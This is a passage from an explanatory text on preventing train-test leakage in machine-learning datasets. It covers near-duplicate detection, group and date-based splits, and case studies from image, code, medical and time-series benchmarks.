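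Features alone cannot show whether two images are copies, because two photographs of similar cars may be as close together as two crops of one photograph. The search therefore only supplies candidates for a stricter check. Barz and Denzler inspected their closest CIFAR pairs by eye. Larson and Leach had too many candidates for that, so they required each pair to pass two automatic tests. At least 100 distinctive points, such as corners of printed shapes, had to match between the two pages, and the recognised text had to score at least 0.2 on a measure of shared passages. By this standard, 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set. The share ranges from 2% for file folders to 82% for specifications.

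Whether a near-duplicate is a leak depends on the intended use. Larson and Leach argue that two copies of the same form should count, because layout is the main clue to a document's type. That is right if the model must handle forms it has never seen, but a company that sorts the same few forms every day would have no reason to exclude them from its test. Human inspection doesn't settle what counts as a near-duplicate either. Barz and Denzler found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images, while an earlier team had reported 8%.

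| Method | Usually recognises a copy after | Can miss a copy after |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of identifiers and literals | reformatting, new comments, reordering, a few new names | renaming throughout, rewriting |
| Perceptual hash | resizing, recompression, uniform brightness changes | flipping, rotating, cropping, padding, rescanning |
| Pixel correlation | recompression, changes in brightness or contrast | flipping, rotating, cropping |
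| Network features with a second check | cropping, colour changes, rescanning, new text on the same form | edits that change the features, or that the second check rejects |

Another method uses the model's behaviour instead of measuring similarity, but it takes much more computation. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's training set. For each test image, they then fitted a formula that takes the training images a network had seen and predicts how well it will do on that test image. The training images with the largest positive weights in the formula tended to be similar pictures of the same class, and the team used them to find leaks in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of satellite images. Each network took 17 seconds on one processor, so all 300,000 took about 59 processor-days. One advantage of this method over measuring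 similarity is that it ranks training images by how much they affect the test result.

### From pairs to groups

Splitting a dataset requires groups of copies, but a search finds only pairs. The simplest way to form groups is to treat similarity as transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same group. Allamanis did this to save time and found that it did not hurt the detector's accuracy. Similarity is not transitive, though, so a group can contain files that are less alike than the matched pairs. If A and B have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.6. After eight such links, the first and last files may have no tokens in common.

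In large image collections, these chains can join too many images into one group. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had this problem while building *E-Waste-Bench*, a dataset of data-centre hardware drawn from 762,129 distinct images, many of which show something else. Their first grouping, which was transitive, put 76,558 product photographs in one group because so many of them showed an object on a plain white background.

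They replaced it with a rule based on centres. The program processes originals before altered copies and larger images before smaller ones. Each image still ungrouped when the program reaches it becomes the centre of a new group, and every other ungrouped image within six bits of that centre joins the group. The largest group then had 943 images, and 70% of the groups contained only one.

Centre-based grouping limits how far a group can spread, but it can still put a matching pair on opposite sides of the split. Suppose A differs from B in five bits, B differs from C in five other bits, and the threshold is six. The transitive rule puts all three together, even though A and C differ in ten bits. If A is the centre, B joins its group and C starts a new one, so B and C can be split up although they are within the threshold. If B had come first, all three would have been in one group.

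### The retail-image study

The cheese photographs show how much these choices matter. The archive has one folder for each cheese name, and splitting the folders by filename left 60.5% of the test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set.

To build a better split, Leis and Ma first used a classifier to discard packaging shots, which left 62,174 images. They put two images in the same group if their file hashes matched, or if both their difference hashes and their average hashes agreed to within two bits. To avoid comparing all 1.9 billion pairs, the program looked up images that had part of a hash in common. This works because if two hashes differ in at most two bits and the program cuts each into three pieces, at least one piece must be identical.

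The grouping was transitive, so the threshold strongly affected the size of the largest group. At two bits, that group had 131 images, the same as when only exact duplicates counted. At six bits, it had 617. Leis and Ma also sampled 400 of the merges that file hashes had missed. The median pixel correlation was 0.9996, as expected for the same photograph saved twice, and they estimated that 0.8% of the merges were wrong. For the pairs that a four-bit threshold would have added, the median correlation was only 0.63.

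Each group of near-duplicates could then contribute at most one image per folder, and the images kept from a group all had to be on the same side of the split. This reduced the 62,174 images to 33,583 distinct photographs. Of the 1,238 cheeses that had seemed to have the required 20 images, only 998 still did.

The two-bit threshold missed some copies. When Leis and Ma checked the extra candidates at four bits, they found 49 nearly identical pairs with one image on each side of the split, affecting at most 0.9% of the 5,317 test images. There may be others, since they did not check all pairs. Still, this is a large improvement on 60.5%.

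Their model scored 26.3% on the new split. On the filename split, combining the accuracies for images with and without a twin gives an overall accuracy of about 37.8%. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because removing duplicates also changed which images were in the training and test sets.

### Checking a threshold

The most direct check is to label a sample of pairs by hand. Allamanis inspected 200 pairs the code detector had matched, and all were real duplicates. Even so, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. More importantly, a sample of matches contains no information about the duplicates the detector missed.

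Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore sampled on both sides of their 100-bit threshold, pairing each scan with its closest candidate. Of 1,000 pairs below the threshold, 989 were duplicates. Of 4,000 pairs above it, 974 were duplicates, many of them different reconstructions of one scan or images taken at different stages of the same examination. So a match is almost always right, but the absence of a match is weak evidence that a scan has no copy. To calculate the share of all duplicates found, one would have to weight each sample by the number of pairs it represents, because the team chose how many pairs to draw from each side.

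For RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach judged 1,528 candidate pairs. They set aside 56 as unclear and found 403 real matches among the other 1,472. The chosen thresholds found 82.9% of these matches and produced no false ones. But every pair in the sample came from the CLIP search, so duplicates outside the ten closest training pages were not counted as misses. The share of all duplicates found is probably lower than 82.9%.

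*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) also did not measure how many duplicates its first step missed. That step used loose thresholds on small thumbnails to select 33,432 of about 4.69 million pairs, which the audit then compared at full resolution. None of the compared pairs from different patients reached a correlation of 0.95, which is reassuring about those pairs but not about the ones the first step excluded.

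An easier check uses the dataset's existing labels. Copies of one picture should usually have the same label, so if loosening the threshold adds many pairs with different labels, those pairs are probably not copies. The right baseline is the rate of label disagreement among exact duplicates, because mined labels can disagree even on identical files. In the cheese archive, 6,164 duplicate groups had more than one label because their images came from more than one folder. Treating every such disagreement as a false match would break up many real groups.

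Plotting the leakage rate against the threshold also helps. If the matches are real copies, a somewhat stricter threshold should hardly change the count, since most copies score far above it. Vangala and colleagues did this for a widely used set of brain scans. At a correlation of 0.98, 460 of the 1,600 test images had a match in training, and at 0.995, 432 still did. At 0.90, the count would have been useless. The typical test image's best match had a correlation of 0.919, so more than half the test set would have counted as leaked.

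The same calculation was run on the chest X-rays as a negative control, since that dataset should produce no matches. The typical best match was 0.900, almost as high as for the brain scans, but only the brain scans had a second cluster of matches close to 1. Without the control, the difference hash's matches for 63% of the brain scans might have been mistaken for evidence of leakage.

### What each error costs

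A missed copy can leave the same example in both training and test sets and inflate the score. The harm from a false match depends on how the builder handles matches. Leis and Ma's procedure discards one usable photograph for each false match. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) reports that the training set shrank from 8,561 images to 2,922 when the developers compared it with the test set using a threshold of seven bits. They had tried several thresholds to keep as many images as possible, but a loss of two thirds is large enough to justify checking by hand how many matches are real.

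False matches are even worse if the builder deletes the matched images from the test set. For the chest X-rays, deleting every match found by the difference hash would have left only 7% of the test set, the scans that looked least like the training data. A model's score could fall on those scans even though there had been no leakage.

Someone auditing a published benchmark has reason to choose a strict threshold, as Kirchhoff et al. and Larson and Leach did, and to report the result as a lower bound. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) uses two thresholds and reports identical and nearly identical images separately, so readers can see how much of the total depends on the looser one. Someone building a new split can use a looser threshold, as long as matched examples stay on the same side and the groups don't chain into one enormous cluster.

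## Keeping examples from one source on one side of the split

Even with every duplicate removed, a model can still identify a test example's source and predict the answer most common for that source. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* while building a collection of texts labelled with real human decisions. One task is to predict whether a GitHub project will accept a pull request, which is a proposed code change. Repositories that accept at least 85% of pull requests supplied 71% of the examples, and repositories that accept fewer than 30% supplied 14%. A model that can identify the repository from file paths or naming habits can therefore often predict the outcome without evaluating the change.

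Spangher and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random accepted example above a random rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a random split, their model scored 0.749, but ranking examples by their repository's acceptance rate alone scored 0.794. When they retrained the model and tested it on repositories absent from training, it scored 0.584. Duplication may explain part of the drop, because 7.6% of the texts had also leaked across the random split as exact copies.

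Examples from one source can also leak through a patient's anatomy, a recording device's background noise, or how the electrodes were attached in one session. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, a software package for checking biomedical models, notes that the risk is highest when a person's outcome stays the same over time or when the measurements are close together. Functions fixed in one commit and brain scans of one patient leak the same way.

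### A random split and a group split

Suppose a dataset has four heart recordings from each of six patients. Patients A, B and C are ill, and D, E and F are healthy. Suppose also that a model has learned nothing about the illness, but can identify each patient by heartbeat and has memorised that patient's label.

If a random split sends each recording to the training set with probability 2/3, the earlier formula for clusters of copies applies, with patients in place of clusters. A test recording has another recording of the same patient in training with probability 1 − (1/3)^3, or about 96%. The model gets all such test recordings right and half of the others by guessing, so its expected score is about 98%.

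A group split assigns patients, rather than individual recordings, to the training or test set. If A, B, D and E go to training and C and F go to the test set, the model has not been trained on recordings from either test patient. Its expected score is therefore 50%, which accurately reflects its performance on new patients.

To make a group split, the builder gives every example a key that identifies its group, such as a patient number or repository name, then assigns each key to one side of the split. In several of their tasks, Spangher and colleagues hash the key and take the remainder after dividing by 10. Groups with remainders 0 to 7 go to training, 8 to validation and 9 to the test set.

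The more common method is to shuffle the list of groups with a fixed random seed, which works until the dataset grows. The same seed puts a longer list in a different order, so test groups can move into training without warning. With a hash, every existing group stays where it was, and a new example from a known repository goes on the same side as the repository's other examples. Hashing also keeps a paper on the same side across tasks. Spangher and colleagues use the paper's title as the key both for predicting which papers a conference will promote to a talk and for predicting which will be highly cited.

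The hash keeps a source on one side of the split only if that source always has the same key. "Acme Inc." and "ACME" would get unrelated remainders and could end up on different sides, so the builder has to standardise names first.

### Which level to hold out

Sources nest inside each other. A line of code belongs to a function, the function to a file, and the file to a repository. A commit can change several files in a repository, and an author can work on several repositories. The level at which the builder splits the dataset determines what the training and test sets can still have in common, and so what the test score estimates.

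| Unit kept whole | What training and test can still share | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Function, file, commit, repository, author | Filling gaps in functions the model has partly seen |
| Function | File, commit, repository, author | New functions in familiar files |
| File | Commit, repository, author | New files in familiar projects |
| Commit | File, repository, author | New changes to familiar projects |
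| Repository | Author, copied code | New projects |
| Author | Repository, copied code | Code by new people |

The nesting is imperfect because two commits can edit the same file and most large repositories have many authors. To hold out both repositories and authors, a builder must either merge all repositories that share an author, which can link many of them into one enormous group, or discard the examples that connect the two sides of the split.

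A company that trains a coding tool on its own repositories will use it on those repositories, so it should hold out commits, preferably later ones. A repository split would underestimate the tool's performance, because in use the tool will have the advantage of knowing the project. A tool that strangers will run on their own projects should be tested with a repository split, because a commit split would overestimate its performance.

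Garg, Yang-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)*, used a split of the first kind. Their system takes a bug report and predicts the file, function and line at fault. One report often leads to fixes in several places, so 393 reports from 11 Python projects became 1,972 examples. Examples from one report share its stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the failure), so a random split of the examples would have put the same trace in training and test. They therefore split by report, with 314 for training, 39 for validation and 40 for testing. They also balanced the split by repository, so that each set has a representative mix of projects.

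This tests C2C on new bugs in projects from its training data, possibly even in the same files. That suits a team that wants to use the system on its own code. The paper also addresses whether C2C generalises across repositories, but the evidence for that is weaker. It shows that the method works with training data from several projects, but not that a trained system would work on a project outside that data.

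Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, took all their examples from a single project, the web framework Django. Their models had to write, complete or repair methods. A class often has its own version of a method that its ancestor also has, so a training example could reveal much of a test example in a different file. To prevent this, they put all ancestors and descendants of a class on the same side of the split, which gave 3,180 training and 359 test examples.

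Their split separates related code more carefully than a split by bug report does, but either way the same project appears in both the training and test data. They allowed this because they wanted to know whether training on one kind of coding task helps with another kind in the same codebase. Holding out a whole repository would have changed the codebase along with the task.

Two datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for testing models that classify time series, show the same choice when the sources are people. Four people performed gestures on two occasions while a watch recorded their movements. GesturePebbleZ1 trains on the first occasion and tests on the second, with all four people in both sets. GesturePebbleZ2 trains on two of the people and tests on the other two. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the archive, covers both datasets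 and counts the first split as leaking because it assumes the model is meant for new wearers. But for a watch that learns its owner's gestures, the first split would be the better test.

If the task is to identify the individual, the test set must instead contain individuals from the training set, recorded on a new occasion. In another UCR dataset, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced an airway-pressure trace. The training set has the first part of each recording and the test set has a later part, so a model can succeed by recognising the recording conditions instead of the pig.

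### Copies that cross groups

A group split keeps copies together only when they are in the same group, so splitting code by project misses files copied between projects. Allamanis measured this on Java-Large, a collection of about 1.9 million Java files. With a random 60:40 split by file, he expects 24.1% of the test files to have a near-copy in training. With the dataset's own split, which keeps whole projects together, the rate is 8.9%. Splitting by project therefore seems to prevent well over half of the leakage, though the comparison is not exact because the two splits may put different shares of files in training, which also affects the rate.

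How much a project split helps depends on where the copies are. In a C# collection that Allamanis had built earlier, most near-duplicates were inside single projects, and many were auto-generated files. He had already removed copies between projects, so a project split would keep most of the remaining copies on one side. It would help much less with files that many projects copy from one popular library. Dataset builders therefore need to remove duplicates as well as split by project. If two repositories share copies, builders need to either remove those copies or put both repositories in the same group.

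Korkmaz found possible duplicates across studies in medical data. He combined gene-activity measurements from 2,015 ovarian-cancer samples in 14 studies and trained a model to predict whether a patient would survive for three years. He held out one study at a time, which should keep each patient's samples on one side of the split, but 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples were still split between the training and test sets. Korkmaz suggests that these are repeated measurements, or samples from one patient that appear in several studies.

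Shared patients can hardly explain most of these pairs. The average sample has about 21 near-identical partners in other studies, far more than one patient is likely to have in 14 studies. Korkmaz counted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.995, and he warns that the number depends on this threshold. Samples of the same kind of tumour may simply resemble each other, as the chest X-rays did. The pairs are a good reason to look for shared patients, but the number of real copies is unknown.

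Korkmaz also argues that the pairs do not inflate the study-by-study score, because that split keeps repeated samples from one study together. But every pair he counted crosses the split, so any real copies among them could raise the score.

The model's AUC was 0.682 with whole studies held out and 0.717 with a random split of the samples. Survival rates differ between studies, so a model can score higher on a random split by recognising which study a sample came from, but this cannot help it rank patients within a single held-out study. The difference is modest compared with the variation between held-out studies, where the score had a standard deviation of 0.079.

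### An audit of 128 time-series datasets

For most public datasets, nobody has checked whether the split separates the sources. Swelam and colleagues tried to check all 128 datasets in the UCR archive. For each, they decided what a new case would be in real use, such as a new patient, a new physical sample or a new recording of a known person. They looked for evidence in the original papers, the archive's documentation and the data. AI agents drafted and reviewed the records, and the human team settled the verdicts that the agents disagreed on or had little confidence in.

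They marked a split as leaking if the evidence showed a shared source or an identical series on both sides, as clean if the relevant sources were separate, and as unknown if the necessary information was missing. The results were:

- 41 datasets leak. In 17 of them, at least one test series is identical to a training series, and in the other 24 the two sets share a source.
- 7 are clean.
- 65 are unknown.
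- 7 have training and test examples from different periods of one continuing process, such as traffic at one detector.
- 8 contain artificial data, for which the question of shared sources does not arise in the same way.

At least 41 splits fail this standard, and some of the unknown ones probably leak too. But the standard depends on a judgment about how the data will be used, as GesturePebbleZ1 shows, so a team with another use in mind would classify some datasets differently. "Clean" means only that the chosen unit differs between the training and test sets, and the device or the recording conditions may still be the same.

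Some datasets lack the information needed to check whether examples from one source stayed on one side of the split. In one dataset of finger-bone outlines from X-rays, nobody can tell whether a patient contributed several images. Another dataset comes from a study that measured 60 samples of meat twice each, and the archive does not record whether both measurements of a sample went to the same side of the split.

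### When nobody recorded the source

Missing source labels can sometimes be recovered from the raw data. In the UCR dataset Wafer, each example is the trace of one sensor during the manufacture of a silicon wafer, but the archive does not record which wafer each trace came from. Swelam and colleagues matched every trace to the original files. They found that 690 wafers and 99 of the 104 production runs were on both sides of the split, and that every training trace had another sensor's trace of the same wafer in the test set.

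A related dataset can also supply missing source identifiers. One UCR dataset labels muscle signals by the person's sex, and another labels the same signals by which of five people produced them. The audit compared the two and found that all five people were in both the training and test sets of the first.

If neither method is possible, the builder can look for examples that are suspiciously similar. The Yoga dataset contains outlines of two actors taken from video frames. No test frame is identical to a training frame, but a typical training frame is at a distance of only 2.09 from its nearest test frame, compared with 23.8 for random pairs, so the two sets almost certainly come from the same footage.

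This kind of evidence is weaker than a recorded key. Two rocks of the same type can have similar spectra, so a close match does not prove that somebody measured one rock twice. Measurements of a single ham can also look different, so the absence of close matches does not prove that each measurement came from a different ham. Documentation can be wrong too. The source for the Worms dataset describes every example as a separate recording of a worm, yet 10 of the 77 test examples are identical to training examples.

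Mined text often contains something that can serve as a grouping key. Spangher and colleagues had 183,708 examples of news headlines, each accompanied by the other headlines on the same front page, so 99% of the headlines also appeared in the text of another example. They took the first 50 characters of each headline on a page, sorted these strings and hashed the result, which gave all examples from one page the same key and produced 21,951 groups. They found the leak because a model had scored 0.86 before the grouping, against about 0.75 in a separate estimate that controlled for other shortcuts.

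A similar split of stories written in response to Reddit prompts used a hash of the prompt as the key. In this dataset, 42.1% of the stories shared a prompt with at least one other story, and some prompts attract far more votes than others. But the dataset did not record who wrote each story, so nobody can check whether the same writer appears on both sides of the split.

A builder who can't recover the right grouping level may be able to hold out groups at a larger level that contains it. If patient numbers are missing but the hospital is known, holding out whole hospitals keeps nearly every patient on one side of the split, but it leaves fewer groups and may make the test harder than the intended use requires. If that is also impossible, the builder should label the split as unknown and claim only performance on further examples from the same collection.

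### When each class has its own pipeline

A group split also fails if the builder collected the two classes in different ways. Each collection method leaves traces in its examples, such as a style of quotation mark, and those traces appear on both sides of the split however carefully the builder separates the groups.

Spangher and colleagues found that formatting revealed the labels in data from the *New Yorker* caption contest, where the task was to distinguish the captions editors had chosen as finalists from other entries. The finalists came from the magazine's own website service and had curly quotation marks, while the other entries came from a research site and had straight ones or none. Even with whole contests held out, a model scored an AUC of 0.996, almost entirely because of the formatting.

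They had the same problem with Wigleaf, an online magazine that publishes an annual list of the 50 best very short stories. The positive examples were stories on the list, and the negative examples were stories that had only reached the longlist. The top-50 entries had links, so the program fetched most of them from the live web. The longlist had no links, so the program found those stories in a web archive. Predicting the label from only where a story had been fetched gave an AUC of 0.90. They fixed this by fetching every story from the archive, which reduced the share of top-50 stories they could recover from about 66% to 45%.

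The table shows their figures before and after such repairs. All are AUCs from simple tests for shortcuts, not from the main models.

| Task | Difference between the classes | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigleaf stories | Live web or archive | Origin of the page alone | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Wigleaf stories | Live web or archive | Word frequencies | 0.799 | 0.541 |
| Caption finalists | Typography | Numerical summary of the text | 0.996 | 0.730 |
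| Television sketches, broadcast or cut | Transcripts by fans or by software | Character patterns | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Removed posts, humour forums | Dates of collection | Character patterns | 0.806 | 0.760 |
| Removed posts, long-form forums | Dates of collection | Character patterns | 0.834 | 0.808 |

In the last two rows, the posts that moderators had removed covered eleven months, while the posts they had kept came from only a few days. A model could therefore identify kept posts by their references to the news of those days. The scores fell only a little after the repair, probably because moderators remove posts for their content, which a model can legitimately learn from.

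Punctuation also differed between the finalists and the other entries. Because editors tidy the finalists' captions, 85% of them ended with a full stop, compared with 69% of the rest. Spangher and colleagues therefore reduced all captions to lower-case letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, and removed the final mark. Afterwards, a character-level model scored only slightly higher than a word-level one (0.573 against 0.562), which suggests that little formatting was left to exploit. However, if the editors really do dislike exclamation marks, removing them also removes part of what the model should learn.

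Their rules for avoiding the problem are mostly simple:

- Collect both classes by the same route, and run the same cleaning program on the raw text of both.
- Before training the main model, see how well a crude model does with character patterns alone.
- Read the features that best predict the label. In the Reddit stories, a fragment of the moderators' removal notice occurred 10,834 times in the low-scoring class and 2,126 times in the other.
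- Treat a nearly perfect score, or one well above an independent estimate, as a leak until somebody has explained it.

Sources sometimes differ in what they publish. The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, while two similar conferences publish only about 5% of their rejections. In a dataset that pools all three, the name of the conference predicts acceptance with an AUC of 0.819. Spangher and colleagues used only ICLR papers and controlled for the year.

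No cleaning or splitting can help when each label's examples come from a different recording session. The UCR dataset GunPointOldVersusYoung contains movements by two actors, recorded in 2003 and again in 2018, and the task is to classify the actor as young or old. Any change in the equipment between those years would predict the label as well as age does, and only new recordings could separate the effects of equipment and age.

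## Assembling the split and deciding what to remove

Near-duplicates and shared sources can each cause leakage, so a dataset builder has to combine both kinds of relation before assigning anything to training or test.

### Combining copies and sources

The usual method treats the dataset as a graph, in which examples are points and relations are links between them. All the examples that a chain of links connects form a connected component. The builder then assigns whole components to training or test:

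1. Link every pair of near-duplicates.
2. Link the examples that share a source, such as a repository or patient.
3. Find the components. A program can start with every example in its own group and merge two groups whenever a link joins them.
4. Take the components from largest to smallest, and give each one to the set that is furthest below its target size.
5. Check the class proportions, and confirm that no link crosses the split.

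Step 2 can link each example from a source to the first one instead of linking every pair. For a source with 494 examples, this gives the same component with 493 links instead of 121,771.

As Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) explain in *Refnd*, a splitting tool for biochemical data, this method guarantees that test examples come from families absent from training, provided the links capture all real relations. In practice, some links may be missing. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) describes a graph of songs that reuse parts of other recordings. If a connecting song is missing from the final graph, two related songs can end up in separate components and on different sides of the split. The paper expects the effect to be small because such songs are at least two links apart in the original data.

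To balance the classes, a builder can group the components by how many examples of each class they contain, then split every group in the same proportion. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) does this for 6,791 pairs of documents, some of which are cases of plagiarism. It puts 20% of each group in the test set, which receives 955 of the 4,777 positive pairs and 404 of the 2,014 negative pairs, or 20% of each class. Balancing is much easier here than with large components, because nearly every document occurs in only one pair and the components are therefore tiny.

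### When one link joins everything

Suppose a dataset has eight functions from four repositories. A and B come from the first, C and D from the second, E and F from the third, and G and H from the fourth. The search finds that B and C are near-duplicates, as are F and G. This gives two components, A–B–C–D and E–F–G–H, so one can go to training and the other to test.

If D is also a near-duplicate of E, the chain A–B–C–D–E–F–G–H connects all eight functions, so any split would separate at least one pair of near-duplicates.

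Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this effect in six collections of instructions and similar texts. They first linked near-duplicate passages, then passages from the same document, and then used both kinds of link together. The table shows the share of passages in the largest component.

| Collection | Near-duplicates only | Same document only | Both |
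|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.17% | 0.06% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.79% | 0.26% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9% | 0.15% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.54% | 0.92% | 10.4% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.5% |

In Doc2Dial, putting the giant component in training would leave only 1.2% of the passages for testing. MyFixit is less of a problem because its largest component fits easily in an 80% training set, but the test set would then contain nothing from it. Zheng and Xu included MyFixit because they already knew it had this problem, so the count of two collections out of six can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

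There are three ways out, each with a different cost.

**Deleting a linking example.** Deleting D from the eight functions leaves A–B–C for training and E–F–G–H for testing. If A, C, E and G are vulnerable and the others safe, the training set now has two vulnerable functions and one safe one. C and E also remain indirectly related, because C comes from the same repository as D, which was a near-duplicate of E. *Refnd* can automate this approach. It cuts large components into densely linked clusters, assigns whole clusters to training or test, and deletes every training example that still has a direct link to a test example. The guarantee in *Constructing benchmark test sets for biological sequence analysis using independent set algorithms* (Petti and Eddy, 2022) also covers only direct links. Each test sequence is less than a chosen percentage identical to any single training sequence.

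**Raising the similarity threshold** from 0.8 to 0.85 would remove the D–E link if that pair had a similarity of 0.82, and would keep the B–C and F–G links if theirs were 0.95. The builder could then keep all eight functions, but D and E would be on opposite sides of the split and as similar as before. *Critical Mass* (2026) measures this effect for a library of molecules. When its rule linked molecules up to a structural distance of 10, one cluster held 95.5% of the library, so an 80/10/10 split was impossible. A limit of 5 made that split possible almost exactly, but the median similarity between a held-out molecule and its closest training molecule rose from 0.427 to 0.566, compared with 0.648 for a random split. Relative to the random split, the limit of 5 therefore achieved only about 37% of the reduction in similarity that the limit of 10 did.

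**The builder can accept some leakage and report it.** If A to D go to training and E to H go to test, one of the four test functions, E, has a near-copy in training. The leakage rate, counted by direct links, is 25%. The builder can publish that rate and give the score with and without E.

A limit on group size can also leave copies of an image in both the training and test sets. In the data-centre hardware dataset described earlier, Lobandi and colleagues put an altered copy in its original's group unless the group would then exceed 500 images. They report a leakage rate of 0, compared with 75% for a random split. But they count a test image as leaked only if a member of its own group is in training, which cannot happen when whole groups stay together. Their rate excludes near-duplicates that the size limit or the centre-based grouping put in different groups, so the true rate may be above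 zero.

### What to do with a pair that crosses the split

When two copies are on opposite sides of a split, the builder can drop one, replace the test copy, move both to the same side, or reduce the weight of the copies.

| Choice | Training size | Class balance | Test difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the training item | Falls | Shifts in training if some classes have more copies | Same test items, but the model can no longer recall them |
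| Drop the test item | Unchanged | Shifts in the test set | Rises, because the remaining items are less like the training data |
| Replace the test item | Unchanged | Unchanged if the new item has the same label | Depends on the new items |
| Keep both on one side | Roughly unchanged | Hard to control if groups are large | Rises, and copies within the test set count several times |
| Down-weight copies | Unchanged | Each set of copies counts once | Leakage remains unless the copies are also on one side |

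Dropping the training item suits a published benchmark, because the test set stays the same and old scores remain comparable. Replacing test items also keeps the benchmark's size, but somebody has to find suitable new items. Barz and Denzler chose replacement for the CIFAR test sets.

Allamanis suggests down-weighting as an alternative to deletion because small variations between copies may help a model become more robust. If a function has three copies, each gets a weight of one third, both in training and in the score. Reweighting corrects only the overcounting, so the builder still has to keep all the copies on the same side of the split.

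SoundDesc, a dataset of 32,979 recordings scraped from the BBC's sound-effects website, shows the effects of two of these choices. Its task is to find the recording that matches a written description. Weck and Serra (2023), in *Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training*, searched the dataset with audio-fingerprinting software and found 3,601 pairs of duplicates, including recordings that overlap only in part.

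They first dropped every training recording with a duplicate in the validation or test set, which removed 1,388 of 23,085 files. The share of descriptions for which the model ranked the right recording first fell from 31.3% to 26.6%. Dropping the same number of files at random gave scores between 29.8% and 30.2%, so the smaller training set explains only about 1.3 points of the 4.7-point drop. On the 648 test recordings that had a duplicate in training, the score fell from 52.2% to 21.6%.

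To avoid losing data in the corrected dataset, Weck and Serra grouped the duplicates, merging pairs that shared a recording. They then assigned each whole group to training, validation or test while preserving the mix of sound categories. The same model scored 27.3% on this split, close to its score after the deletions.

A second split also kept together nature recordings with the same date, recordist and topic, and the score fell to 20.4%. Weck and Serra suggest that the model had previously exploited similarities between recordings from one session, such as background noise. But keeping sessions whole also makes the test harder, because the model may now have to distinguish two recordings of the same hovering fly with the same birds in the background. Some of the 6.9-point drop could come from this added difficulty.

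*PhreshPhish* takes the opposite approach and drops test pages that are too similar to any training page. It compares pages by word frequency, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection, because the kit behind a phishing site is usually unknown and cannot be used for grouping. Locality-sensitive hashing makes the search fast enough for a collection of about 617,000 pages.

The published pseudocode contains an error, so anyone copying the method should follow this description instead. When a candidate training page is far enough from the test page, the pseudocode adds the training page to the test set. It should keep the test page instead, and only if every candidate is far enough away.

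### What a split by date adds

*PhreshPhish* splits its pages by date, with the oldest 70% in training and the newest 30% in test, so it could not simply move similar pages to the same side. Moving a test page into training would let the model learn from the test period, and moving a training page into test would add older pages to the test set. *PhreshPhish* splits phishing and legitimate pages separately to preserve the class proportions, so the two classes can have different cut-off dates.

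Splitting by date tests whether a model still works as phishing campaigns and web technology change. A model trained on a random sample of the whole period has learned from the methods used in every month it is tested on, whereas a deployed detector has only past data. However, a score on later data reflects both the absence of copies and the change in the material itself, so a drop from the random-split score does not measure leakage alone.

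Date order does not remove copies, since people keep copying old code and reusing old kits. The vulnerability dataset VulSpot therefore combines dates with near-duplicate groups. Ouchebara and Dupont link functions that share at least 80% of their sequences of five tokens, and build the split as follows:

1. Sort the commits by the date on which somebody first published the flaw they fix.
2. Assign the earliest 80% to training, the next 10% to validation and the last 10% to test, keeping each commit whole and balancing the types of flaw.
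3. Drop a function from a later set if an earlier set contains a member of its near-duplicate group.

The last step removed 4,517 of the 283,361 C and C++ functions. That is only 1.6% of the dataset, but all of them came from the validation and test sets. The published totals imply that 415 of the removed functions were vulnerable, or about 12% of the vulnerable functions in those two sets.

Ouchebara and Dupont also calculated what share of vulnerable test functions would have a near-duplicate in training under different splits. The share is 57% when functions are split at random, mostly because a function's own repaired version is in training. Splitting at random by commit reduces it to 16%, and their method reduces it to 0%. The 0% covers only near-duplicates that their search can find, because they used the same groups to make the split and to count the near-duplicates.

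A second split holds out a random 10% of projects, because a date split still tests mostly on projects that are also in the training data. The Linux kernel supplies 75% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions, and only 337 of the 1,548 vulnerable functions in the date-based test set come from other projects. A good score there may show only that the model can find new flaws in Linux. The project holdout has 1,635 vulnerable functions, far fewer than the kernel's total, so the kernel must be in the training set. This split therefore tests whether a model trained largely on Linux works on other software. Neither split can replace the other, and a tool meant to find new flaws in unfamiliar projects should do well on both.

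### When similarity is a matter of degree

Copied code is usually easy to distinguish from unrelated code, but proteins show every degree of similarity because they share evolutionary ancestors. For proteins, the similarity threshold the builder chooses therefore determines what the test measures.

PDBBind is a database of 19,443 protein–ligand complexes. A ligand is a molecule that attaches to a protein, as many drugs do, and the usual task is to predict how strongly it binds. Many proteins and ligands in the standard test set also occur in the training data. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) points out that splitting by date would not solve this, because chemists keep developing new drugs for well-known proteins and testing old drugs on new proteins.

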